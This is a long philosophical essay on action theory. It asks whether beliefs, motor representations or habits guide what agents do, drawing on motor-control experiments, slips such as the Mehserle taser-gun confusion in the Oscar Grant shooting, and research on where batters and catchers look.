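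Abilities can also explain why an agent has the beliefs that guide her. On her way home from work, a woman needs many short-lived beliefs, such as the belief that the bus is now over there. Hornsby points out that the woman's ability to get home includes the capacities that give her these beliefs as she goes. On this account, beliefs still guide the journey, but she couldn't have had all of them when she set out.

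### From intention to movement

Research on motor control gives a more detailed account of what someone is doing when she does something she is simply able to do. The process runs roughly as follows when a woman picks up a mug:

1. She forms an intention to pick it up.
2. Her motor system selects a motor programme, a pattern of commands for the movement. Her hand must open to fit the mug, avoid the milk jug and arrive at a speed that suits the grip and the mug's weight.
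3. As the commands go out, the motor system uses them to predict where her hand will be and what her senses will register.
4. It compares the prediction with the signals that come back from her eyes and arm, and adjusts the movement to reduce any difference.

Steps 2 to 4 overlap and repeat while the hand is moving. In *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) argue that explicit reasoning couldn't normally carry out these steps, because there are too many requirements to meet in too little time. The hand alone can move in more than twenty independent ways. They also argue that the motor system represents outcomes as well as muscle movements. In some experiments, people or monkeys grasped objects with ordinary pliers, which close when the hand closes, and with reverse pliers, which close when the hand opens. Some markers of motor activity correlated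 with the grasping rather than the finger movements.

The best evidence that the last step can happen without the agent's noticing comes from experiments on pointing. Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping*, describe one that Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc published in 1986. People looked at and pointed to a light that appeared off to one side. On randomly chosen trials, the light jumped a little nearer or further away while their eyes were moving towards it. Vision is poor during such rapid eye movements, and the movements usually fall slightly short anyway, so a small jump looks like an ordinary miss. The apparatus hid the hand as soon as it started to move.

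None of the participants could report that the light had jumped, but their hands landed at its new position. The movements took about as long as those towards a stationary light and were just as smooth, with no sign of a second movement at the end. Since the participants couldn't see their hands, they can't have corrected the error by watching the gap between finger and light. Their motor systems must have compared the light's new position with an estimate of where the hand was.

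People may fail to report something that they noticed faintly. Merritt, Seergobin and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Online Motor Control Is Intact in Parkinson's Disease*, therefore tested awareness separately. They showed 14 people with Parkinson's disease and 14 healthy people pairs of displays and asked in which one the light had jumped. Participants noticed jumps of 7 centimetres but not jumps of 3.5 centimetres. When reaching for the light, both groups corrected for jumps of either size, and a jump didn't make the movement longer.

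A defender of the belief view could say that these people had an unconscious belief about where the light was. Their brains certainly registered its new position. But for the small jumps, this information guided their hands without being available when they had to say which light had moved. Unlike most beliefs, it is also hard to keep from affecting what one does. Gaveau and colleagues describe another experiment, in which people were told to stop at once if the light visibly jumped just as their hand set off. They sometimes followed the light to its new place instead. In a third experiment, people had to point away from a light that jumped. Their deliberate response took about a fifth of a second to begin, and by then their hands had already started to move the wrong way.

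In the experiment with the stop instruction, people knew that they were supposed to stop and had no intention of following the light. The mechanism was still carrying out the intention they had when they set off, which was to point at the light. Their hands therefore went against their current beliefs about what to do, though only for a fraction of a second and when they were moving fast.

### Motor schemata and the interface problem

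When Sam shaves, he makes dozens of strokes with the razor, and he surely doesn't form an intention for each. David-Hillel Ruben used this kind of skilled activity to object to the causal theory of action, on which an action is intentional because an intention causes it. *Embodied Rational Agency* (Luthra 2013) reports Clarke's reply that a stroke can be intentional because Sam's intention to shave causes it in the right way, even if none of his intentions represents that stroke. Clarke explains how the intention causes the stroke by appealing to motor schemata, which are stored patterns for kinds of movement that leave details such as force and direction open. Sam's intention activates the schema, and the position of the razor and the feel of his skin determine the details.

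This view posits fewer intentions than the appeal to hidden intentions that Douskos objected to, because one intention can control a long series of movements. It may also help explain what it means for an intention to cause an action "in the right way". Davidson's climber loosened his hold because his desire and belief unnerved him, not because he was carrying out a plan to let go. *The Problem of Causal Deviance* (2025) describes a widely disputed proposal that the missing element in such cases is motor representations. On this proposal, an intention causes an action in the right way only if it works through motor representations.

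But it isn't clear how an intention could activate the right schema. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call this the interface problem. If you were strapped to a spinning wheel that was about to plunge you into freezing water, with a lever on your right and a button on your left, you might decide to pull the lever. You could put the content of your intention into a sentence, but not the content of the motor representations that guide your reach. Yet those representations also represent reaching for that lever, and it can't be an accident that they match your intention.

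The difficulty is that motor representations seem to differ in format from intentions and other thoughts. A map and a page of directions can represent the same route, but someone has to translate between them to find out whether they agree. Butterfill and Sinigaglia offer evidence that motor representations and thoughts differ in this way. People are less accurate at judging whether a picture shows a left or a right hand when the hand's position would be awkward to hold, which suggests that they imagine moving their own hand into it. They show no such effect with rotated letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that damages the motor system, can do both tasks but don't show this difference between hands and letters. Similarly, anyone can suppose that they are picking up a cup on the far side of the street, but it is very hard to imagine the movement as though one were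 making it. The limits of the body seem to constrain motor imagination, and Butterfill and Sinigaglia doubt that this is because of beliefs about what one can do.

This bears on Vetter's argument about the drinker and her mug. Vetter allowed that a true representation of what the drinker can do might save her from guesswork, even if it fell short of knowledge. A motor system that can't represent reaching across the street plausibly provides such a representation, and it would never include telepathy among the ways of getting the mug.

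Butterfill and Sinigaglia propose that an intention can specify an action without any translation. Someone who points at a map and says "Follow this route!" picks out a route without describing it. Similarly, a surgeon might imagine several ways of gripping a delicate structure with tweezers, hit on a good one and think "Do that!". Her intention would then be about that grip because it defers to a motor representation of it.

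Critics quoted in *Skilled bodily capacities* (2019) object that this presupposes a solution to the problem. Presumably they worry that the word "that" must already pick out the right motor representation, which is the kind of link that needed explaining. They suggest instead that a causal process leads from intentions to motor representations and preserves their content. Butterfill and Sinigaglia had considered this kind of answer and thought it little better than a guess, because nobody knew anything about how intentions would be translated into motor representations.

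The belief view has the same problem, so this doesn't favour it. If a belief about the best way to hold the tweezers guided the surgeon's fingers, its content would also have to match the commands to her muscles, despite the same difference in format. On either view, intentions must somehow produce results in the motor system, and adding beliefs doesn't explain how.

### Which grip and which finger

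So far the mechanisms seem to explain how someone acts, not which ability she uses. The woman's motor system explains how her hand reaches the mug, but she had already settled on picking it up. Douskos would attribute her control of the movement to skill, not habit. Intellectualism has much the same limitation. Bach remarks that knowing a way to do something may explain why a person does it in that way, but not why she does it at all or instead of something else.

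The reply is that every action contains smaller selections. The woman can take the mug by its handle or round its body, and with either hand. She is able to grasp it in any of these ways, but she uses only one. If she has burnt her thumb, a belief about the burn may determine which grip she uses. Otherwise her motor system will probably select the grip, based on where the handle is and what she is about to do with the mug. Butterfill and Sinigaglia give the example of a heavy frying pan, where the best grasp for carrying it safely may not be the best for emptying it.

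Luthra gives several reasons to think that people's beliefs don't settle such details. Someone who has tied her shoes for thirty years usually can't say how she does it until she watches herself. Luthra reports discovering this way that one props up the first loop with the middle finger while making the second. A fielder running for a high ball adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays the same, which brings him to where the ball will land. Most players don't know they do this, and some skilled players have false beliefs about their technique. Finally, a pitcher who releases the ball a moment too late is clumsy, but we don't call him irrational, as we might if he had chosen a bad means to his end.

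The argument from mistakes is weaker than it looks, because the belief view can also count the pitcher's error as clumsy rather than irrational if he had a true belief about when to release the ball but his arm was slow. The fielder is a better example because his beliefs about where he is going don't include the angle that determines how fast he runs, so something else must be keeping that angle constant.

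A defender of the belief view could say that these selections are not the agent's own. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) distinguishes control by an agent from control by a system inside her. For example, her early visual system may control its own processing without her controlling it. If her choice of grip is also controlled only by a system inside her, it falls outside the selection question, which is about what agents do.

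But Shepherd counts behaviour as the agent's own exercise of control when it serves a state of hers, such as an intention, and the grip serves her intention to drink. Luthra argues more directly that such capacities can be part of an agent's control without being rational capacities. An orchestra plays well partly because its cellist does, even though that ability is the cellist's and not the orchestra's. Similarly, a violinist plays in tune partly because of mechanisms that place her fingers, but she is still the one playing in tune. She may reasonably apologise to the other players if she misses a note, but she would probably not apologise for a fault in her digestion.

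This seems right, but the belief view still has something to explain. Most of these selections occur because the agent has already selected a larger action. The woman's motor system picks a grip for the mug because she wants a drink, and it wouldn't have picked one if she had decided to go for a walk. She can also override it by deciding to use her left hand. The mechanisms therefore best explain selections among ways of doing what an agent already intends, but why she is making tea still needs another explanation.

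However, the level at which intention stops and motor control begins is not fixed. A beginner at the piano may have to decide which finger to use for each note, while an experienced pianist decides only to play the piece. Practice can thus shift a choice the agent once made deliberately to the motor system. After that, a belief about fingering may explain how she came to use her fourth finger on a certain note, but not why she uses it tonight.

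### Relying on the body without evidence

Luthra argues that it isn't rash for the woman to try to lift the mug, even if she has no belief that she can. On this view, people are entitled by default to rely on their physical abilities, and they need no evidence that those abilities are working.

Luthra's model is Tyler Burge's account of perception. A child who believes there is a dog in front of her because she sees one has no evidence that her eyes are reliable, yet her belief is reasonable. It would be hard to get such evidence without already trusting one's senses. According to Luthra, reaching is similar. A person's arms are part of the equipment she acts with, and agents normally rely on such equipment without checking it first. When the equipment is reliable, their success isn't luck.

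A critic might object that reliability isn't enough to entitle me to depend on something, since someone else's car may be perfectly reliable even if I know nothing about it. Luthra discusses this example in connection with perception, and the answer is that relying on one's own capacities is part of how they normally work, whereas a stranger's car has no such role in one's life. This answer is reasonable for reaching and walking but less convincing for skills that have to be learned. Luthra says that someone who knows that juggling is difficult and that she never learned it isn't entitled to rely on her abilities to juggle, but that she would be without such evidence. That seems too generous to someone who has never heard of juggling, since she is not at all reliable at it.

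The entitlement weakens Vetter's charge that without knowledge of our abilities we would be guessing. Someone who reaches for a mug without any belief about her arm may be acting reasonably, and if her motor system has already narrowed down the options, she isn't guessing in the ordinary sense. But an entitlement doesn't explain why she reaches. Luthra shows at most that she can be justified in reaching without believing that she can. She may still have that belief, and it may be part of why she reaches.

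The account also distinguishes lacking a belief from having a contrary one. It permits a person with no opinion about whether she can lift the mug to rely on her arm, but not a person with good evidence that she can't. Davidson's condition on intention was similar, since it ruled out only what the agent believes to be impossible. Both conditions are easier to satisfy than the belief view's requirement that the agent believe she has the ability. They also allow that someone who is sure she can't do something would succeed if she tried.

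## Slips: acting from habit against what one believes

A defender of the belief view can concede that the motor system controls grips and finger movements without giving up much. But people also have beliefs about where roads lead, and they normally act on them when choosing which way to turn at a junction. Suppose a woman has just moved house. She returns the rental truck, gets into her own car to go home, and finds herself parking outside her old flat. She hasn't forgotten the move, which took up most of her day. In *Out of Habit*, Amaya uses slips like this to argue that habits, rather than beliefs, sometimes guide intentional actions.

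### The principle that slips threaten

Amaya formulates doxastic guidance as the principle that if someone acts with an intention, her beliefs about how to carry it out guide what she does by identifying the means. These beliefs therefore also explain the action and show why it made sense to her. Philosophers who reduce intentions to desires and beliefs are more or less bound to accept this principle. Many who treat intentions as plans accept it too, because they think plans reflect the agent's beliefs about means.

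Some apparent exceptions are consistent with the principle. A woman who absently taps her foot while she works isn't trying to achieve anything by it, so there is no means for her to have a belief about. Motor schemata do serve an end, but they are processes inside the agent, and the principle covers only the attitudes and states of a person that make sense of what she does.

Neither excuse applies to the woman who drives to her old flat. She is trying to get home, and she turns left at the lights to get there. Her belief about where she lives would normally determine which way she turns, but she believes that her home is to the right.

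According to Amaya, someone slips when she sets out to do something she knows how to do but, without changing her mind, does something else. Her mistake lies in how she carries out her intention, not in her judgment about what to do or her resolve to do it. A slip differs from forgetting, say, to go home, because in a slip the intention does move her to act.

### The shooting of Oscar Grant

Amaya's main example is the killing of Oscar Grant, who was 22 and unarmed. Early on 1 January 2009, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) police officers detained several men, including Grant, on a station platform in Oakland, California, after a fight on a train. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Mehserle* (2012) describes what followed. Officer Anthony Pirone pinned Grant's neck with his knees as Grant lay face down. Grant said that he couldn't breathe and that he surrendered. Another officer, Johannes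 Mehserle, was trying to handcuff him. Mehserle announced that he was going to tase Grant, stood up, and shot him in the back with a handgun. Grant died a few hours later.

Mehserle testified that he had meant to use his taser, an electric stun weapon, and didn't know that he had drawn his gun until he heard the shot. He is right-handed and wore the gun on his right side. The taser was on his left, positioned so that he could draw it across his body with his right hand. It was bright yellow and weighed less than a third as much as the black gun. He had received six and a half hours of taser training, with 10 to 15 practice draws. In Police1's *Force Science explains "slips-and-capture errors"*, Bill Lewinski, an expert witness for the defence, estimates that Mehserle had practised drawing his gun 50 times a week for about two years, or roughly 5,000 times.

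The prosecution argued that the killing was intentional and that nobody could reasonably have confused two such different weapons. In the six earlier mix-ups that the defence had found, the officer wore both weapons on the same side, and the prosecutor told the jury that no officer had ever mixed up weapons worn on opposite sides. After the verdict the defence learned of two such cases, in Arizona in 2004 and Kentucky in 2008. Other evidence counted against Mehserle too. He had drawn his taser twice in less than three minutes on the platform, and he tugged at the gun three times before it came out. Afterwards he told Pirone that he had thought Grant was going for a gun, and didn't mention a mix-up. KQED's *BART Releases Report With New Details of Officers' Roles in Oscar Grant Killing* reports that investigators whom BART hired in 2009 concluded from the video that he had meant to draw the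 gun, though they hadn't been able to interview him. His lawyer called that conclusion unsupported, according to SFBay's *Report cites 'deficient' police tactics in Oscar Grant shooting*.

The jury acquitted Mehserle of murder and voluntary manslaughter and convicted him of involuntary manslaughter. He received a two-year sentence and served 11 months. The trial judge thought the jury had accepted that the mix-up happened but found it grossly negligent, and the appeal court agreed that a killing can be unintentional without being an accident in the legal sense.

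If the investigators were right, there was no slip. Amaya grants that the truth about Mehserle's state of mind may differ from the account given in court, and the argument doesn't depend on this one case. Kroll, Melinek and colleagues (2022), in *Confusion between firearms and electrical weapons as a factor in police shootings*, found 18 probable mix-ups between 2001 and April 2021, or about four for every million times that officers fired a taser. Williams (2023), in *Weapon Confusion*, examined 20 such shootings and found evidence of capture errors, in which a well-practised routine takes over from the one the person meant to perform. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stun gun or handgun* reports that some experts call Lewinski's version of this idea junk science. Driving to one's old home by mistake is a less disputed example.

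Amaya also separates the slip from other mistakes Mehserle may have made. If he decided to tase a man who had already surrendered, that was an error of judgement, and racial prejudice might help to explain it. But prejudice wouldn't explain why he reached for the gun after deciding to use the taser.

### Whether a slip is an intentional action

A defender of doxastic guidance can say that the principle doesn't apply to slips because they aren't intentional actions. Davidson held that whoever acts with an intention does something intentional under some description. A naval officer who sinks the *Bismarck*, believing it to be the *Tirpitz*, intentionally sinks the approaching ship, though he doesn't intentionally sink the *Bismarck*. Some philosophers, including Pollard, have argued that a slip isn't intentional under any description.

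Amaya answers by describing the slip piece by piece. Mehserle drew the weapon on his right, held it in both hands and pulled the trigger. None of this was a reflex, and the gun didn't go off by itself. Amaya's answer works better for the driver than for Mehserle. She can see which road she is taking, and if a passenger asked, she could say she was turning left. Mehserle may have known only that he was drawing a weapon, and under that description he made no mistake.

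Perhaps the woman's intention caused her driving, but in the wrong way, much as nerves made Davidson's climber let go of the rope. On one common diagnosis, the content of the climber's attitude doesn't shape what he does, since an equally alarming thought about something else might also have loosened his grip. Amaya replies that in a slip the content does make a difference. If the woman had set out to buy milk, she would probably have driven to a shop. Similarly, Mehserle stepped back, as using a taser requires, and fired once, although his firearms training was to fire several shots. He also drew the weapon next to his stronger hand, which is an approved way for an officer to subdue a suspect, rather than reaching for his wallet or car keys.

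According to Amaya, the intention shapes the act but doesn't fully determine it, because people can carry out most intentions in several ways and need further information to choose one. In a slip, only part of what the agent knows comes to mind in time. The driver's intention to go home rules out the road to the airport, but to rule out the road to her old flat she would also need to remember that she has moved, and her mind is on something else.

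Another objection compares slips with the Stroop task, in which people have to name the colour of a word's letters. When the word "red" appears in blue letters, for example, they are slow to say "blue" and sometimes say "red", because practised readers can't help reading. A habit might interfere with a driver's agency in the same way. Her turn to the left would then be something that went wrong with her action, not an action of hers.

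Amaya sees several differences between slips and the Stroop effect. People doing the Stroop task struggle to name the colour because reading gets in the way, but the driver shows no sign of struggling to turn right. Knowing about the Stroop interference doesn't remove it, whereas noticing that one is about to slip usually prevents the slip. A literate person starts reading a word just because it is in view, but the driver's habit of going to the flat depends on an intention to go home. She acquired the habit by acting successfully on such intentions.

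The Oakland case fits this answer less well than the drive does. Amaya takes the deftness of Mehserle's movements as a sign that he wasn't also trying to reach for the taser, but Mehserle failed three times to free the gun. Lewinski thinks Mehserle tugged at an angle suited to the taser and then moved his thumb as if to switch it on. If so, he may have been performing parts of two routines at once, which looks more like interference. But Lewinski was a defence witness, and the investigators drew the opposite conclusion from the video, so the case is weak evidence either way.

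Accounts also differ on whether someone who slips acts for a reason. On one account, a person acts for a reason only if she judges, or would judge if she considered it, that her intentions and beliefs justify what she is doing. The driver doesn't meet this condition, because she would turn round as soon as she thought about it. On the account Amaya prefers, the action need only come from a reasonable disposition, one that generally tracks reasons and that the agent acquired partly because it does. The driver's habit meets this condition, because driving this way got her home for years.

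Amaya compares such a habit to reasoning by default. The woman is going home and this is how she goes home, so she turns left unless something to the contrary occurs to her. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder object that habits have no content and so can't make an action rational. Amaya replies that the habit can be a readiness to pass from a certain kind of intention to a certain kind of action, and doesn't have to serve as a premise. In this it resembles the capacity to draw a conclusion from premises, which Carroll's tortoise lacks and which no extra premise could give it.

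On this account, whether someone acts for a reason depends on her past. Amaya accepts that a habit produced by drugs or conditioning might not give its owner a reason, so two drivers with the same thoughts and tendencies could turn left at the same lights and only one of them be acting for a reason. Some philosophers will find that hard to believe, but the selection question doesn't depend on it. They might call the slip deviant, blame interference, or deny that the woman had a reason. These replies may save doxastic guidance as a principle about intentional action, but they don't identify a belief about the route that made her turn left, and those who give them usually concede that there wasn't one.

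### Whether a false belief explains it

A false belief would explain the slip. Perhaps the woman believed for a few minutes that she still lived at the flat. Many philosophers think that beliefs are dispositions, so a habit that has worked for years might look like a belief about the way home.

Amaya proposes a test for whether someone is acting from belief or from habit, based on how she responds to new circumstances. A belief combines with a person's other beliefs and desires, so it can lead her to do things she has never done before. Suppose the driver hears on the radio that the usual road to the flat is closed. If she believes she lives there, she should work out a detour, even one she has never driven. If she is only following a habit, thinking about the route will probably remind her that she has moved. Slips normally fit the second case, since they repeat a practised routine and stop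 when the agent notices what she is doing.

The same test applies to Mehserle. If he believed his taser was on his right, and knew that his weapons were on opposite sides, he would have reached to his left if he had decided to use his gun instead. He also knew that he had to draw the taser across his body, so he might have reached for the right-hand holster with his left hand. Amaya thinks he probably would have done neither.

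This judgement rests on research about slips in general. Amaya cites work by the psychologists James Reason and Abigail Sellen, both from 1990, as showing robust frequency effects, meaning that the wrong action tends to be one the person has rehearsed more than the right one. Diary studies of everyday slips likewise suggest that the wrong action is usually familiar and suited to the context. A slip that produced new behaviour would be a rare exception.

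The frequency effects alone don't decide the matter, because a belief that someone has relied on for years may also come to mind more easily than one she formed this week. A defender of the false-belief explanation would therefore also expect her to drive to the old address quite often. The absence of new behaviour is better evidence, but nobody knows what Mehserle would have done if he had decided to shoot, and a false belief that lasted two seconds would hardly have had time to combine with anything. Amaya accepts that some beliefs are too short-lived to spread, but replies that they could still have led to other actions. The drive is again the more useful case, because it may last twenty minutes, long enough for a false belief to affect what the woman plans for the evening.

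Mehserle had drawn his taser correctly twice in the previous three minutes. This counts against the suggestion that he was confused about how he was wearing his weapons, though BART gave its officers different belts on different shifts and the taser wasn't always in the same place. It is also a difficulty for the habit explanation, since the habit of reaching for the gun didn't take over either time. Amaya would presumably point to the haste and confusion of the last moments, when Mehserle was struggling with Grant's arm and people were shouting.

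The false-belief explanation is more plausible for why Mehserle pulled the trigger than for why he drew the gun. Once he had the gun in his hand, he behaved like someone who took it for a taser, and the appeal court describes him as believing that he was tasing Grant. Amaya thinks it gratuitous to attribute such a belief to him. That seems too strict, given his testimony that he learned otherwise only when he heard the shot. But the belief may have resulted from the slip, if he assumed that he had drawn his taser because that was what he had set out to do. The belief would then help explain why he pulled the trigger, but not why his hand went to the right.

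### Whether the mind is divided

A belief might fail to combine with others because the mind is divided into fragments. Philosophers such as David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker have argued that a person can have separate bodies of belief that guide her in different situations. The driver might use one body of belief at the wheel, which includes the belief that she lives at the flat, and another when she fills in forms, which includes her new address.

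Amaya accepts that minds are fragmented to some extent, but argues that beliefs remain sensitive to evidence. To believe something is partly to be disposed to regard it as true, so fragments tend to merge when the person gets the right information. Habits are less sensitive to evidence because they are products of past practice. When the woman learns that the road no longer leads home, she doesn't lose her tendency to take it, although noticing her mistake on a particular evening is enough to make her turn round.

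The measures that prevent slips seem to support this. Amaya thinks that reminding people in advance does little good, and that retraining them or putting a physical obstacle in their way works better. *Former BART officer testifies in his own defense* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that Mehserle's instructor had warned him about confusing his gun and his taser. But Amaya points out that officers never practised with the taser while wearing their guns. After the shooting, BART required officers to wear the taser on their weaker side and draw it with their weaker hand. Williams concludes that changes in policy and training haven't ended such shootings but may have made them less frequent.

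People also react differently to slips and to conflicting beliefs. Someone whose beliefs conflict may need to have the conflict explained to her, and may then try to explain it away. Someone who slips usually sees at once that she knew better. Amaya cites Mehserle, who put his hands to his head, exclaimed that he had shot Grant and, according to Amaya, didn't try to justify using his gun. The court record is less clear, because Mehserle also said he had thought Grant was going for a gun. That remark could be an attempt at justification, or it could explain why he used force at all, since he gave the same reason in court for deciding to use the taser. This ambiguity makes him a poor example of someone who immediately admits a slip.

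A defender of fragmentation can say that the two bodies of belief haven't merged because the old one is active only while the driver is driving, and that the other becomes active when she notices her mistake. This is hard to refute. But if the supposed fragment only ever makes her take one familiar road, and nothing she learns about where she lives affects it, then it adds nothing to what the habit already explains.

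### What belief still contributes

Amaya doesn't deny that beliefs play a part in a slip. The driver believes that the light is green and that the car in front is slowing down, and she acts on those beliefs. Her intention to go home explains why she is driving at all. The habit selects the route, much as Sam's habit selected his right cheek. But Sam's beliefs didn't favour either cheek, while the driver's beliefs favour the other road, so slips count more strongly against the belief view than habits like Sam's do.

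On Amaya's account, however, the driver slips because her knowledge that she has moved doesn't come to mind in time, not because the habit overpowers a belief she is thinking about. A defender of the belief view may find this reassuring, but he also relies on stored beliefs to explain routines that people perform without thinking. If a stored belief can guide the woman's hands as she makes tea, it isn't obvious why her stored belief about her address can't guide her driving. He could answer that stored beliefs need some attention to take effect, but then he can't appeal to them so freely to explain what people do while thinking about something else.

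Some slips affect what an agent does as well as how she does it. When the woman in the kitchen means to make coffee and finds herself holding a teabag, habit explains why she is making tea instead. Amaya's account fits this case less easily, because it treats a habit as a way of carrying out an intention, and making tea is not a way of making coffee. Amaya could say that the woman also intended, more generally, to make a hot drink, and that she carried out this intention in her usual way, out of habit.

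Psycholinguists have used slips of the tongue to build models of how people produce speech. Amaya's doctoral dissertation, *Slips* (2012), proposes to use other slips in the same way to understand action, including action that goes well. Amaya argues that a bad result needn't come from a faulty process. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, for example, traced many errors about probability to rules of thumb that would be reasonable to use in everyday life.

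Suppose the woman drove to her flat the evening before she moved, when her habit and her beliefs agreed. If the habit could take her there the next day against her beliefs, it could presumably have done so the day before with little help from them. Her beliefs may still have guided her along with the habit, or her belief that she lived there may have kept her from stopping to reconsider. Amaya concludes only that we shouldn't assume, without further evidence, that belief guided her. This removes a common reason for accepting the belief view, which is that most of what people do accords with their beliefs.

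All of this concerns beliefs about means. The driver acts against her belief about the way home. Like most people with a habit, though, she does not doubt that she can do what it leads her to do.

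## Whether a disposition that guides action is already a belief

The driver who turns towards her old flat would correct herself as soon as she thought about where she lives. Skilled players can also act contrary to their beliefs about how to achieve their ends, but they do so successfully, often for their whole careers. A batter may be sure that she keeps her eyes on the ball until it meets the bat, though she looks ahead of it at least once on the way. Something must guide her eyes to the right place. A defender of the belief view can say that whatever guides them is a belief, even though she would deny having it. Whether this claim is justified depends on what belief involves.

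### Where batters look

Coaches in many sports tell players to watch the ball. Brownstein and Michaelson (2015), in *Doing without believing*, draw on research suggesting that players don't do this in the way they think. When a baseball travelling at 60 miles per hour is 5.5 feet from the plate, its direction from the batter changes by about 1,100 degrees per second, and a professional's gaze doesn't seem to turn faster than about 150 degrees per second. Batters follow the ball for a while after the pitcher releases it, then flick their eyes to a point further along its path and wait for it to arrive. Kishita, Ueda and Kashino (2020), in *Eye and Head Movements of Elite Baseball Players in Real Batting*, found such flicks in six current professionals facing former professional pitchers. According to *Are predictive saccades linked to the processing of peripheral information?*, players of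 cricket, table tennis and squash also look ahead, generally to where the ball will bounce if it is going to.

Mann, Spratford and Abernethy (2013), in *The Head Tracks and Gaze Predicts*, compared two of the world's best cricket batters with two good club players. Each faced 18 balls at 120 kilometres per hour from a machine hidden behind a film of a bowler. When the ball bounced short or at a medium distance, the elite batters always looked ahead twice, first to where it would bounce and then to where the bat would meet it. On medium-distance balls, their gaze was always close to the bat at contact, compared with 13% of the time for the club players.

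Batters look ahead of the ball, but Mann and colleagues doubt that they do so because it is too fast to follow. The elite batters turned their heads so closely in step with the ball that they could have followed it by keeping their eyes still in their heads. If so, they could have either followed the ball or looked ahead, and they looked ahead, which makes their eye movements an example of the selection question and not just of a physical limit.

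It is less clear that the batters had false beliefs about what they were doing. Brownstein and Michaelson presume that most batters think they follow the ball all the way, but they cite no survey of batters. Justin Langer, a former Australian international, told Mann and colleagues that he found it unbelievable that batters don't watch the ball hit the bat, since he could see markings on the ball at that moment. Elite players who say this may be right about the moment of contact and wrong only about what comes before it. Some players may also be right about some of what comes before. *Studies of Vision in Cricket*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment in which nine young players in New Zealand used four different strategies before the bounce, including following the ball smoothly. The balls in that experiment were slower, at 61 to 90 kilometres per hour.

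### What people who can catch believe

Research on catching is better evidence, because the researchers asked people what they thought. If a ball is on course to hit someone in the eye, the angle of her gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly. It rises even as the ball comes down, because the ball is also getting closer. If the ball is going to drop short, her gaze rises and then falls, and if it is going over her head, her gaze rises faster and faster. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2009) explain in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* that people catch a ball by running at whatever speed keeps their gaze rising at a decreasing rate. This differs slightly from Luthra's description of the fielder, who kept the angle the same.

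Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who thought they were good at ball games how they would know whether to run forwards or backwards. Only one, a physics graduate student trying to work out the answer from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and that student got the details wrong. The others cited experience or said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight. A catcher can't see when the ball reaches that point, because her gaze keeps rising smoothly as the ball passes through it.

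In the second experiment, the researchers explained what the angle of gaze was and asked 24 students to imagine watching five kinds of throw. The students' descriptions were up to 98% accurate for the other throws, but only 28% accurate for a ball caught at eye level. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were just as confident about this throw as about the others, and those who played a lot of sport did no better than those who didn't.

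The third experiment made it easier for people to answer correctly by having nine students pay attention to their gaze while catching balls and, after each throw, choose from seven descriptions of how their gaze had moved. On the catch closest to eye level, one student chose correctly. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed constant, and two said that it had dropped sharply at the end, when the film showed it still rising.

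The six were not far wrong, because by the end of such a catch the gaze is hardly rising at all. Reed and colleagues reply that people control their running by equally subtle changes at steeper angles, so they must be able to detect them. But this shows only that their motor systems can detect the changes, not that the people could have noticed them. The two who said that their gaze had dropped are harder to explain away, as are the many students in the second experiment who expected it to drop, because anyone who ran so as to make their gaze drop would miss the ball.

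Reed and colleagues think that even the correct answers came from a false theory. People imagine the ball's flight from the side and reason that their gaze must rise and fall with the ball, since their eyes follow it. For a ball that drops short, the theory happens to give the right answer. This would explain why people were equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

### The argument against intellectualism

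Brownstein and Michaelson use players like these to argue against intellectualism about know-how. Applied to a batter, the argument runs as follows:

1. If intellectualism is true, a batter who knows how to hit a baseball knows, of the way she actually hits it, that it is a way for her to hit it.
2. Whoever knows something also believes it.
3. The way she hits it includes looking ahead of the ball. She doesn't believe that this is a way for her to hit it, and would say that she follows the ball throughout.
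4. Yet if anyone knows how to hit a baseball, a professional batter does.
5. So intellectualism is false.

The batter doesn't doubt that she can hit the ball. She is wrong only about how she does it, so the argument concerns a means belief, not her ability belief. But some intellectualists connect the two. Boylan (2024) proposes in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able* that knowing how to do something is, very roughly, knowing the answer to a question about one's abilities. One of Boylan's examples is a pianist whose broken finger has healed badly. We can say that he still knows how to play his concerto, because he knows how he could have played it, and also that he no longer knows how, because he hasn't worked out a way to play it with four fingers. The batter seems to be a problem for this proposal too, because she knows *that* she is able to hit the ball, but her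 explanation of *how* she is able to is partly false.

One of the argument's predecessors was based on sleepwalkers who drive cars and amnesic patients who solve puzzles they can't remember learning to solve. Brownstein and Michaelson find it plausible that such people have unconscious beliefs, which would explain, for example, why a hungry sleepwalker usually looks in the refrigerator and not in the washing machine.

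Yuri Cath's example of a juggler is harder to answer. Jodie sometimes has vivid false memories of learning to do things, and she has a device that detects them and is almost never wrong. The day after a clown teaches her to juggle, the device wrongly reports that her memory of the lesson is false. Jodie sensibly trusts it. She stops believing that she knows how to juggle, and that the method she remembers is a way to do it. Cath judges that she still knows how, so her knowledge can't consist in a belief that she has given up. Brownstein and Michaelson see no reason to say that she still has the belief unconsciously, except to save intellectualism.

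Brownstein and Michaelson prefer real cases to Jodie's story. The story depends on science fiction, a freak error that Jodie fails to notice, and her being unable to tell her hallucinations from her memories despite being otherwise healthy. An intellectualist could deny that she knows how to juggle, but not that professional batters know how to bat. Brownstein and Michaelson also point out that people's judgements about thought experiments can depend on irrelevant things such as word order and even the font. The story is also of limited use in explaining which abilities an agent exercises, because it ends before anyone hands Jodie three balls, so we don't learn whether she would juggle them.

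An intellectualist can also give up the second premise, that whoever knows something believes it. Berit Brogaard treats knowledge as a general kind that includes beliefs, perceptions and even some abilities. On this view, the batter's know-how is an ability that counts as knowledge and requires no belief. Brownstein and Michaelson wonder whether this is still intellectualism, because Ryle's followers also say that know-how is an ability and doesn't require belief. The two sides may differ only about whether to call ability and belief fundamentally the same sort of thing.

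### The reply that an implicit belief guides the player

Brownstein and Michaelson think the intellectualist's best reply is to insist that the batter does have the right belief, but only implicitly. On this view, the belief guides what she does although she can't report it and may deny it. Stanley and Williamson already held that thinking of a way of acting in a "practical" manner involves having certain complex dispositions. They could add that the batter may be unable to access a belief held in this manner when a reporter asks her how she does it.

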